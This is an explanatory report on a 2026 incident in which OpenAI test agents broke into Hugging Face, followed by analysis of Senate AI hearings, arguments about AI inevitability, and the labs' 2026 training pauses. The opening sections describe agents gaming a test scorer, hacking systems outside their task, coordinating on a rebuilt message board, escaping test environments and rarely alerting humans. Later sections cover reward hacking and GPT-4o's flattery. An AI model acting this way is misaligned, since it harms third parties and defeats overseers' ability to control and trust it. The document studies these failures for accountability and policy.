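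Most of the agents never found the board. But of the 533 that were active on it as the attack grew, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in, so joining was not a rare malfunction. About 95 per cent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Five datasets were the only customer content involved, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

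### Why the agents did it

OpenAI says the main cause was that agents tried to cheat by looking up solutions online. Wijk and colleagues give a slightly different account, in which most agents already had the hidden text because they had worked out how the test generated it. These agents had also read a paper about the test and inferred from it that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answer. They attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

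They were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version did not check the method, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, about 60 did so mainly to understand the scorer, and roughly 30 mostly to find solutions or records of earlier attempts. These figures are rough because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They warn that it made mistakes and that they could not rule out deliberate deception.

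Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the AI had not known it was hacking, but the records that Wijk and colleagues read a few weeks later make this hard to believe. Many agents wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and some wondered whether the attack was ethical. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

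A few agents refused to take part. Another vetoed a proposal to email a researcher asking for access to a private dataset, because it considered this social engineering. But no agent tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that had considered it.

### How training creates a tendency

The way developers make a language model helps explain where such behaviour comes from. A language model is a very large set of numbers that determine how likely it is to produce each possible next piece of text. Developers first adjust the numbers until the model predicts existing text well. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, and a person or a program scores each attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

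A model can learn to search for hidden files without anyone writing a rule that tells it to. If attempts that include such a search tend to score well in training, the model will search more often, sometimes in tasks unlike the ones it trained on. It already has many such tendencies, or dispositions, before its first customer uses it.

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Jack Clark (2025) recalls an early example from 2016, when he worked at OpenAI, before he co-founded Anthropic. OpenAI researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of for finishing. The program learned to drive in circles through the same high-scoring target, crashing and catching fire each time, and never completed the race.

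An impossible task creates a similar problem. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for an apparent success, *s* points for stopping and reporting that the task can't be done, and −*k* points for cheating that it detects. If it detects a share *d* of the cheating, then training favours cheating over stopping whenever

(1 − *d*) − *dk* > *s*

If stopping and detected cheating both score zero, cheating has a higher expected score than stopping unless the grader catches every case. If stopping scores *s* = 0.3 and detected cheating is penalised by *k* = 1, cheating has the higher expected score only when the grader catches less than 35 per cent of cases. These numbers are invented, but in a real system the developer sets the rewards and can improve the grader, while the user can do neither.

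OpenAI found signs of this in its own records. During a training run that contributed to the research model, the model increasingly looked for hidden files and probed the limits of its tools, and the training reinforced this behaviour. Agents also sent each other unauthorised messages more often. OpenAI thinks the messages began because it had trained agents to work together on tasks.

OpenAI says only that the reinforcement may have contributed to what happened in July, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the training. After the break-in became public, METR called for independent inquiries to try to trace such behaviour to particular training runs, The Decoder reported. Until somebody does that, the explanation depends on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI is nevertheless acting on that explanation by expanding its use of graders that reward a model for stopping safely or saying that a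 task is broken, which amounts to raising *s*, and by training agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

### An update that flattered everyone

A model's tendency can reach the public all at once. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. Users soon complained that the updated model praised bad ideas and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

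OpenAI first said that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer explanation in May, it said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, the changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because its automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had gone well.

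A study that Clark describes in the same newsletter helps explain why the trial did not reveal the problem. Researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50 per cent more often than people did. Participants rated the flattering answers about 9 per cent higher in quality, but those answers made them more certain they were right and less willing to repair a quarrel.

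A person who gave GPT-4o a thumbs-up for a pleasant answer was using the feature as OpenAI intended. No user chose to make the model flatter 500 million other people. Somebody who knew about the flattery could ask for blunt criticism, but the people who most needed it were perhaps the least likely to ask. OpenAI could fix the problem for everyone by restoring the previous version.

### Tests, refusals and staged access

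OpenAI's testing choices also affected what happened in July. To find out what its models could do, it ran them without many of the protections that its customers' versions have. When it later added the usual ChatGPT instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into surrounding systems during the test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system that monitors models' written reasoning, but did not run it on these tests. The company says the current version of that system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

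Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several other chances to act. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The managers who handled a related breakdown in early July did not understand how significant this was. Their repairs happened to clear the board, and they restarted the tests.

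OpenAI has since isolated its test environments more strictly and paused some training. It now monitors the reasoning of all its more capable models when they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face fixed the flaws that had let the agents in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and arranged for serious alerts to reach someone within minutes any day of the week.

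On 20 September another OpenAI agent got out of its test environment. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the training run continue for two more hours.

Developers also decide what a model will refuse to do. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to analyse the records of the attack, their safety filters blocked the requests. Other companies had designed these filters long before the attack, and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face had to use GLM-5.2 instead, a model that anyone can download and run on their own computers.

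Staged access can reduce that drawback by giving some people abilities that the developer withholds from others. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety rules. Two days later it began releasing a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, while limiting the model's full abilities to a small group of testers. It plans to gradually relax the restrictions for more organisations. Staged access makes misuse by customers less likely, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which agents carried out during OpenAI's own tests.

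### Does an agent have aims of its own?

John Danaher described an exception to neutrality in an IEET piece written before these incidents. He notes that for most of history a technology could affect the world only if people made it and used it, so people always shared the praise or blame. He argues that technology would stop being neutral if it developed its own preferences and acted on them. He thought AI was close to this but had not reached it.

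The July agents only partly fit Danaher's description. They were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set, although they used methods that its instructions excluded. But many of them also tried to help what they called the "collective", a goal that OpenAI had not given them. Some took part in experiments that were likely to ruin their own results, because the information might help other agents to cheat. OpenAI's training in teamwork may have produced this goal, but it could still be the agents' own, just as people's preferences can be their own when they come from their upbringing.

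Clark calls AI systems "creatures" and says that developers grow them more than they make them. A sceptic could object that all talk of an AI system's aims is loose, since the racing program had a score and an algorithm and did not want anything. The agents' behaviour is indeed not evidence that they feel desire or deserve blame, but Clark's worries don't depend on whether AI systems are self-aware.

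A more modest definition is enough for predicting harm. Under it, a system has an aim if it tries another route to the same result when somebody blocks its first. The July agents meet this definition, because after OpenAI's repairs wiped out their message board, agents in the next tests soon set up another. Unlike a gun in a locked safe, an agent in a closed environment may look for a way out, and anyone who relies on the environment to contain it has to plan for that.

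### Developers and testers as users

Defenders of neutrality can best reply that OpenAI's staff were users too. They chose the test, left the protections off, let some agents run for days and missed the warnings. If a boiler explodes because someone ran it carelessly, we blame that person even though they didn't intend the explosion. On this view, what happened in July was bad use by a very powerful user.

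Public officials have mostly treated it this way. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety (Khaleej Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, 2026). No court has tested these claims.

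OpenAI answered that California was singling it out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. If so, the problem is more likely to come from how companies currently build these systems than from one team's carelessness, though all the companies may be careless.

The reply also fits David Morrow's definition of neutrality, which allows for harm by decent people who act in ignorance. OpenAI's testers did not know what the agents would do. Danaher worries that this definition makes neutrality too easy to establish, and would count only ignorance that deserves blame. Some of OpenAI's ignorance may deserve blame, because one of its teams had seen warning signs in May. The incident therefore does little to undermine neutrality as a claim about where blame belongs.

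The conclusion that people should focus on use is harder to defend. A defender could take the trained model as given and say that its operators only need to run it carefully. The hundredfold improvement from ChatGPT's usual protections is good evidence that this helps, but the number of runs also matters. Suppose that one run in 1,000 would lead to a serious break-in. The chance of at least one break-in among 10,000 independent runs is then 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99 per cent. A hundredfold improvement reduces this to about 10 per cent, but a break-in is almost certain again if the company carries out a million runs. The July agents were also not independent, since a single agent's message board eventually drew in about 1,200 agents.

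OpenAI no longer thinks that careful operation is enough. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem, but now attributes it to models that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. Better security can contain such a model, but changing its tendencies requires different training.

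A defender of the argument can count training as a kind of use. "Focus on how people use AI" would then include what developers reward, how persistent they make a model, whether they test it before their safeguards are ready, and who gets access to it. These are sensible things to focus on, but they are the choices about developing and releasing AI that the original argument excluded.

Hugging Face was not using OpenAI's agents. It could have fixed the flaws in its own systems sooner, but advice about using AI well would not have protected it from a test it didn't know about. That protection depended on OpenAI's decisions before the test began and on any rules governing those decisions.

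## The US Senate's AI hearings: does calling AI inevitable excuse inaction?

Congress could have set rules for tests like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But as of September 2026 it had done little to rein in AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Critics of the inevitability claim think one reason is that lawmakers who believe nobody can stop AI may see no point in deciding whether companies should build it, or under what conditions.

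In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a paper that discusses the US Senate, Leach (2026) argues that belief in inevitability makes a legislator's job easier, because problems that would otherwise need difficult laws start to look like facts of nature. Michael Rothschild expressed this attitude about capitalism, which he thought was inevitable, when he said that being for or against a natural phenomenon was a waste of time.

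### Six hearings and 21 witnesses

Leach studied six hearings on the "Oversight of AI" that a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held in 2023 and 2024. Three were about how to regulate AI in general. The other three were about journalism, faked election videos, and what people who had worked inside AI companies had seen there. Leach chose early hearings because Langdon Winner had argued that people have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology.

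The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. Leach noted who each worked for, marked passages of about three lines that expressed a view of AI, and grouped these into themes. Three themes stood out. Participants said that AI would bring enormous benefits, that it was inevitable, and that American companies had to lead so that AI would reflect American values.

Leach's evidence for the second theme comes from four people, including William Dally, Senator Cory Booker and Sam Altman. Dally, chief scientist at Nvidia, said the AI genie was out of the bottle because anyone could read the published algorithms and send the software anywhere. Booker also said nobody could put the genie back. Altman, who runs OpenAI, did not call AI inevitable, but Leach thinks he assumed it, because he spoke as if his company's only choices were to release powerful systems gradually or to build one in secret and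 release it all at once.

The fourth was Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee. In March 2023, an open letter had asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Blumenthal said of this pause at the second hearing, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach concludes that the logic of inevitability had led Blumenthal to believe that Congress would not slow AI development or meaningfully shape it.

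The study is good evidence that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, but much weaker evidence that the executives caused the senators to do so. Booker used the genie image in May 2023, four months before Dally did, so he can't have picked it up from Dally's testimony. Influence is more plausible in the first hearing, where Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical, and Blumenthal and Booker both dismissed the idea soon afterwards. But the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, also told Booker that a pause was unrealistic. They may all have reached the same view separately by watching companies race to copy ChatGPT.

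Leach also overstates how far the industry dominated the hearings. The study at one point counts ten industry representatives among sixteen participants, but its own appendix lists 21 witnesses and labels only eight simply as "tech industry". Several others had mixed or former ties to the industry, including Marcus and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who also signed the letter. Leach set out to find understandings that served the industry, and does not mention anyone else checking the coding or count the passages under each theme. To show that executives influenced senators, a researcher would need to know what the senators believed before they met the executives, or compare them with similar senators who never did.

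### What the senators wanted instead

The official record of the second hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), gives a different impression of Blumenthal. He called AI "an inexorable flow of development" that people could condemn or regret but that was real. But he then suggested licences for companies doing high-risk development, tests by independent outsiders, and legal limits on some uses. He had already concluded that the country needed a regulatory agency.

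When Blumenthal spoke about a pause, he compared the AI race to the Gold Rush, when everybody was trying to reach the gold and there were no rules and few law enforcers. Leach quotes this as a sign of resignation. Later in the same hearing, though, Blumenthal used the comparison to argue for rules, saying that voluntary promises from companies were not enough. Leach is right that he dismissed a pause, but the record doesn't support the claim that he had given up on shaping AI.

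Much the same is true of the first hearing (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). Blumenthal warned that America's adversaries would not stop, but he endorsed "safeguards and protections". Booker made his remark about the genie while asking how to set up a new agency, after praising the several agencies that regulate cars. Marcus replied that there were "more genies yet to come from more bottles", such as machines that could improve themselves.

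That seems right. Dally's point about copying software applies only to systems that already exist, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told the second hearing that chip-making had far more bottlenecks than software.

In September 2023 Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley announced a plan for AI legislation. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) reports that Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of the year, and that an independent body would issue licences. Only licensed companies could work on models like GPT-4, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). These companies would have to test models for possible harm before release and disclose any problems that arose afterwards. The Georgetown research centre CSET lists legal accountability for harm among the plan's other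 aims.

Some of Senator Blumenthal's colleagues thought existing laws were enough. He replied that cars and medical devices still needed specific rules despite general safety laws, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*.

These are all upstream choices, and licensing can work much like a pause. If a regulator can refuse a licence, a company that fails the tests has to stop until it passes. At the first hearing, Altman opposed a pause for a fixed number of months, but suggested that the government might require licences and tests before companies developed or released models above some level of capability. When Senator Peter Welch compared this to licensing a nuclear reactor, Altman called it a great analogy.

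### "Just a tool"

Montgomery came closest of the witnesses to setting upstream choices aside, and she relied on the claim that technology is neutral. She told the first hearing that AI was at its core "just a tool", and that tools could serve different purposes. IBM therefore wanted Congress to regulate specific uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under its proposal, the riskiest uses would face the strictest rules, companies would have to assess the effects of those uses, and people would have to be told when they were talking to a machine.

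These rules are sensible, but they apply when somebody puts a system to use, so they would have done little about the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during testing. Montgomery did not hold the position very firmly, since she agreed with Booker that she could imagine a specialised agency.

### Why Congress did so little

Congress has never passed the licensing plan. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026.

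Belief in inevitability may have contributed to this, but there are several other explanations, none of which depends on that belief. Hawley told the first hearing that companies usually captured the agencies meant to regulate them, and he preferred to let people sue. Senator Dick Durbin said the Senate was designed to slow things down. In September 2026, President Trump called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), while House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation.

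Members of Congress have also become bolder since 2023. The Frontier Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026, would require audits of AI developers and let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Another bill would require developers to maintain a way to shut down their systems.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest in September, with a bill that would pause work on the most advanced systems until a new department had written safety rules, and permanently ban superintelligence. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison. The Los Angeles Times considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, so Blumenthal's forecast about a pause may well remain correct. But two members of Congress have now proposed the pause that he and Booker treated as out of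 the question.

### Whether to call the doctor

The worst defense of inaction is an old fallacy, which Cicero set out in *On Fate* in 44 BC. Suppose you are ill. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor. If you are fated not to recover, a doctor can't help. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who accepted it would never do anything.

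Chrysippus, who led the Stoic school in Athens in the third century BC, believed in fate but rejected the conclusion. According to Cicero, he thought some outcomes were fixed whatever people did, such as Socrates dying on a particular day. But other outcomes depend on something else happening too. If Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, we can't add "whether or not he has an opponent", because nobody can wrestle alone. In the same way, you may be fated to recover *by* calling a doctor.

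If fate guarantees both your call to the doctor and your recovery, then you will certainly recover. But it doesn't follow that you would have recovered without calling, and the idle argument depends on that claim.

We can test a forecast about AI by adding "whatever Congress does" and checking whether it still holds. "Somebody, somewhere, will eventually build powerful AI" might still hold. "An American company will build it by 2030 without any outside inspection" doesn't, because Congress could require inspections. Anyone who makes the second forecast is assuming that Congress won't act, so Congress can't use it as a reason not to act.

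Booker came close to this mistake. "There will be no pause," he said, according to CBS News' *Father of ChatGPT*. "There's no enforcement body to enforce a pause." He was right that no such body existed, but Congress can create enforcement bodies, and he was discussing how to create one that same afternoon.

Booker has only one vote out of a hundred, so if he expected his colleagues to reject a pause, he had good reason to work on something else. The same reasoning makes much less sense for the Senate as a whole, which would be predicting its own decision. If enough senators keep quiet about a measure because they expect the others to oppose it, they may never find out how many of them wanted it.

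Chrysippus's reply shows that acting can matter in a world ruled by fate, but not that any particular action will work. Calling a doctor is useless if the doctor has no treatment. Blumenthal's worry that foreign rivals would carry on during an American pause is a doubt about whether the pause would work, not a version of the idle argument. To answer him, a supporter of the pause would need evidence about how far behind those rivals were and whether they might agree to stop too.

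### Do people come to like what they expect?

People might also start to view something more favorably because they think it is inevitable, without being persuaded by any argument.

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002) tested this in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*. Shortly before the 2000 American presidential election, they gave 288 people different versions of a survey, which made a victory for George W. Bush or Al Gore seem more or less likely. Republicans and Democrats both found a candidate more desirable when he seemed more likely to win, even if he belonged to the other party. People with no party did not show the effect. In a second experiment, they told 203 students that changes in tuition fees were more or less likely, and found a similar pattern when the changes were large enough to matter to the students.

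Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, studied real events instead. San Francisco restricted the sale of plastic water bottles, Ontario banned smoking in some public places, and Donald Trump became president. In each case, people were more inclined to accept the change in the days just after it took effect than in the days just before. Laurin registered the plan for one of the three studies in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. The studies support the same general idea as the 2002 experiments but don't directly replicate them.

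They also suggest that expecting something changes people's views less than living with it does. By the day before Trump's inauguration, nobody seriously doubted that he would become president, yet people's views still shifted when he took office. If AI is similar, people may judge a proposed system more critically before its release than after, which is a reason to debate it early.

Being almost certain that a change is coming can even have the opposite effect. In earlier experiments, reported in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012), Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons told people about restrictions such as lower speed limits. People who thought a restriction was definitely coming tended to defend it, but those who thought it might still fail tended to resist it. So telling an audience that AI is *probably* unstoppable might provoke them instead of calming them.

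None of these experiments was about AI, and none measured support for regulation. A person can like a technology and still want the government to license it, as most people do with cars. Blumenthal thought AI was coming but still repeatedly called it scary. Researchers could test the effect on support for regulation more directly by telling one randomly chosen group that powerful AI was certain, telling another that governments could still prevent it, and asking both whether companies should need a licence. People in the first group might give up on rules because they feel helpless rather than because they like AI, so the researchers should ask separately whether people like AI and whether they think anyone can control it.

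### Dafoe's reply

Allan Dafoe gives the best defence of talking about what people cannot change. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, host Rob Wiblin suggested that some scholars attack determinism because they are morally outraged when people adopt harmful technologies and then say competition left them no choice. Dafoe agreed that critics make this argument about AI. They say that treating powerful AI as certain deprives citizens of the chance to imagine something else.

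He replied that "a naive model of what's possible" serves reformers badly. When one group pushes, others may push back, so history isn't just the sum of everyone's efforts. His examples include Germany and Japan, whose economies returned to their pre-war paths within about a decade of being devastated in the Second World War. Reformers should therefore find out where resistance is strong and put their energy where it will have a lasting effect.

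An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Let *e* be the delay that a measure causes directly, and *r* the share of it that other people's reactions cancel. The delay that remains is

*e*(1 − *r*)

A brief delay for every company can slow AI more than a campaign to stop one company, even though the campaign looks far more ambitious. Suppose campaigners persuade one company to stop for a year, but its rivals hire its engineers and win its customers, cancelling 95 per cent of the effect. That leaves about 18 days of delay. A testing rule that holds up every company for a month, and loses 20 per cent of its effect to work that moves abroad, leaves 24 days.

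This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that admitting limits is the same as giving up. It also describes Blumenthal better than Leach does, since Blumenthal set aside a pause he thought impossible and worked on licensing. But three years later Congress had passed neither, so his sense of what was possible was probably not reliable enough to justify dismissing a pause in a few sentences.

The reply therefore depends on an honest estimate of *r*. Dafoe works for a company that builds frontier models, though he held his views on determinism before he joined it. An executive who says that regulation is futile also has an obvious interest in being believed. German and Japanese recovery is a questionable guide to how hard it would be to change the course of AI, because nearly everybody in those countries wanted to rebuild, and resistance to change is more plausible when the people in a system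 want the same thing.

Leach notices a related tension in the testimony. Industry witnesses suggest that AI is unstoppable, but also so fragile that strict rules could hold it back. Both claims can be true if they are about different places. Altman worried that an American agency might slow American companies enough for China or somebody else to progress faster. But if rules can change which country leads, they can change something important, and the argument has moved from whether regulation works to which regulation does more good than harm.

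### Are the critics underestimating AI?

Some people who reject inevitability also play down the technology. Leach writes that AI models "copy" rather than learn or understand, and that they will never become the "everything machines" that companies promise. A defender of inevitability can fairly answer that such critics have misjudged how quickly AI is improving.

Leach is right that many claims at the hearings lacked evidence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more without explaining the figure, and senators repeated hopes about curing cancer as if companies had already fulfilled them. But Bengio told the second hearing that AI systems "are not just copying", because they combine information from many sources. Someone who thought AI only copies would have been poorly prepared for the agents that broke into Hugging Face three years later.

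Underestimating AI can also excuse inaction. A senator who believes models only copy may reasonably wonder why anyone should need a licence to build one. The argument that AI is avoidable because it doesn't work also gets weaker each time a new model does something the last one couldn't.

The objection to inevitability doesn't depend on this assumption. Bengio thought AI might become dangerous within a few years, and also that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. That figure was a rough guess. People can consistently expect rapid progress and believe that laws can affect where it leads. Some people at AI companies seem to agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, supports the Sanders bill because he thinks superintelligence could go either "extremely right or extremely wrong".

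## The AI laboratories' pauses of 2026

Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both testified at the Senate hearings of 2023, where several participants dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic. Both men had written that nobody could stop AI, yet by the end of 2026 their companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had each paused some of their own training. These pauses directly test the claim that powerful AI is inevitable, since few people have more influence than Altman and Amodei over when it arrives.

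### What the builders believed

On 25 May 2015, Altman told Elon Musk by email that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested that Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, could launch a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a non-profit to make the technology belong to the world. OpenAI opened that December. (The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces it with many others.)

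Altman accepted that AI was inevitable, but he focused on who built it rather than on how people used it. His plan also gave Google a new competitor. When OpenAI released ChatGPT seven years later, other companies rushed to copy it, so his belief that nobody could stop AI probably helped to speed it up.

Amodei took a similar view in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in 2025. He called the technology's progress "inexorable" and wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He thought people could change the order in which companies build things, the applications they choose and the way AI reaches the public. He did not mention changing the speed of progress.

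In January 2026 Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In the same essay he criticised people who think AI is bound to end in disaster. Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes him calling this "a false and self-fulfilling belief", and objects that Amodei also says flatly that others will go ahead regardless. The objection is fair, because believing that a race is unstoppable can be self-fulfilling in the same way.

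In February, Anthropic changed its safety policy in line with that belief. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. There is a reasonable argument for this, since a careful company that stops alone may leave less careful ones ahead. But if every company adopted the same rule, none would stop in a close race, however dangerous it became.

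By September, Amodei wanted to slow work on AI because AI had begun to speed up its own development (recursive self-improvement) and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thought "an extra year or two" before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment (making models reliably do what people intend).

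Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. Models then could not deceive or cheat in any significant way, so he compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. That is a good argument about laboratory research, but legislators could also have used the time. But Congress didn't pass a licensing law in the three years after 2023, so it might have wasted a longer delay too.

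In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" but asked for laws to slow it. These positions are compatible if pausing means stopping development and pacing means making each step take longer. But he has given up the view that nobody can influence AI's speed, and he now says the risks depend heavily on the choices of those who build and govern it.

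Altman has moved further. A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, they wrote that their company would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same. If they all made and kept that promise, Altman's 2015 answer would be wrong, at least for a while. But such a promise is easy for a company to make when it doesn't yet have to act on it.

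### What they stopped, and for how long

In August 2026, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the dates of this pause. Anthropic described its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes Anthropic's autumn measures.

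| Announced or reported | Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models it was preparing to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement-learning environments, and outside tests of cyber abilities | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days |
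| September | OpenAI | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

(Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training.)

OpenAI had immediate reasons to pause. Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026) attributed the August slowdown to concerns about security and alignment. In September a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. A factory may also stop a production line after an accident, so these pauses are weak evidence that a company would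 slow down just to give everyone more time.

Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of that. Amodei said that no incident or suspected incident had caused it, and that the company would extend it if security was still unsatisfactory in January.

Both companies benefited from their pauses. OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and The Tribune reports that some escaped their closed environments, moved between systems and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that popular web software uses. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI then repaired the flaws it had found and resumed training with internet access blocked.

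Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and began moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is little guide to how serious the issues were, but this work at least partly answers Amodei's old question of what anyone would do with extra time.

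According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's proposals, he called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, but only 6 to 12 per cent of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks the world needs. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which UA.News says will make up for part of the lost time.

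Anthropic's other measure is to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this almost laughable. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 to 50 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and now says that slowing to 85 km/h would have been more accurate.

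Some rough arithmetic supports him. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would follow once recursive self-improvement took off. Under Anthropic's 14-day rule, six waits would total 84 days. Under the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require, they would total 360 to 540 days, or about 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait. So the proposed law might just produce the year that Amodei wants, but Anthropic's own rule almost certainly wouldn't.

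### Did rivals use the gap?

If the inevitability claim is right, other companies should fill any gap a cautious one leaves. Freedom Bunker points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding agents. It also quotes a reaction that contrasts Google's progress with Amodei's wish for the government to step in.

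Google didn't stop. But large models take months to train and test, so Google had probably started work on at least the first of these releases before OpenAI's September pause. Amodei also announced Anthropic's delay after the last release. To find out whether Google hurried because its rivals had slowed down, someone would need to compare its internal schedules from before and after their pauses.

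OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Free Press Journal. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has an interest in persuading governments to put its rivals under the same restrictions.

### Objections to pacing

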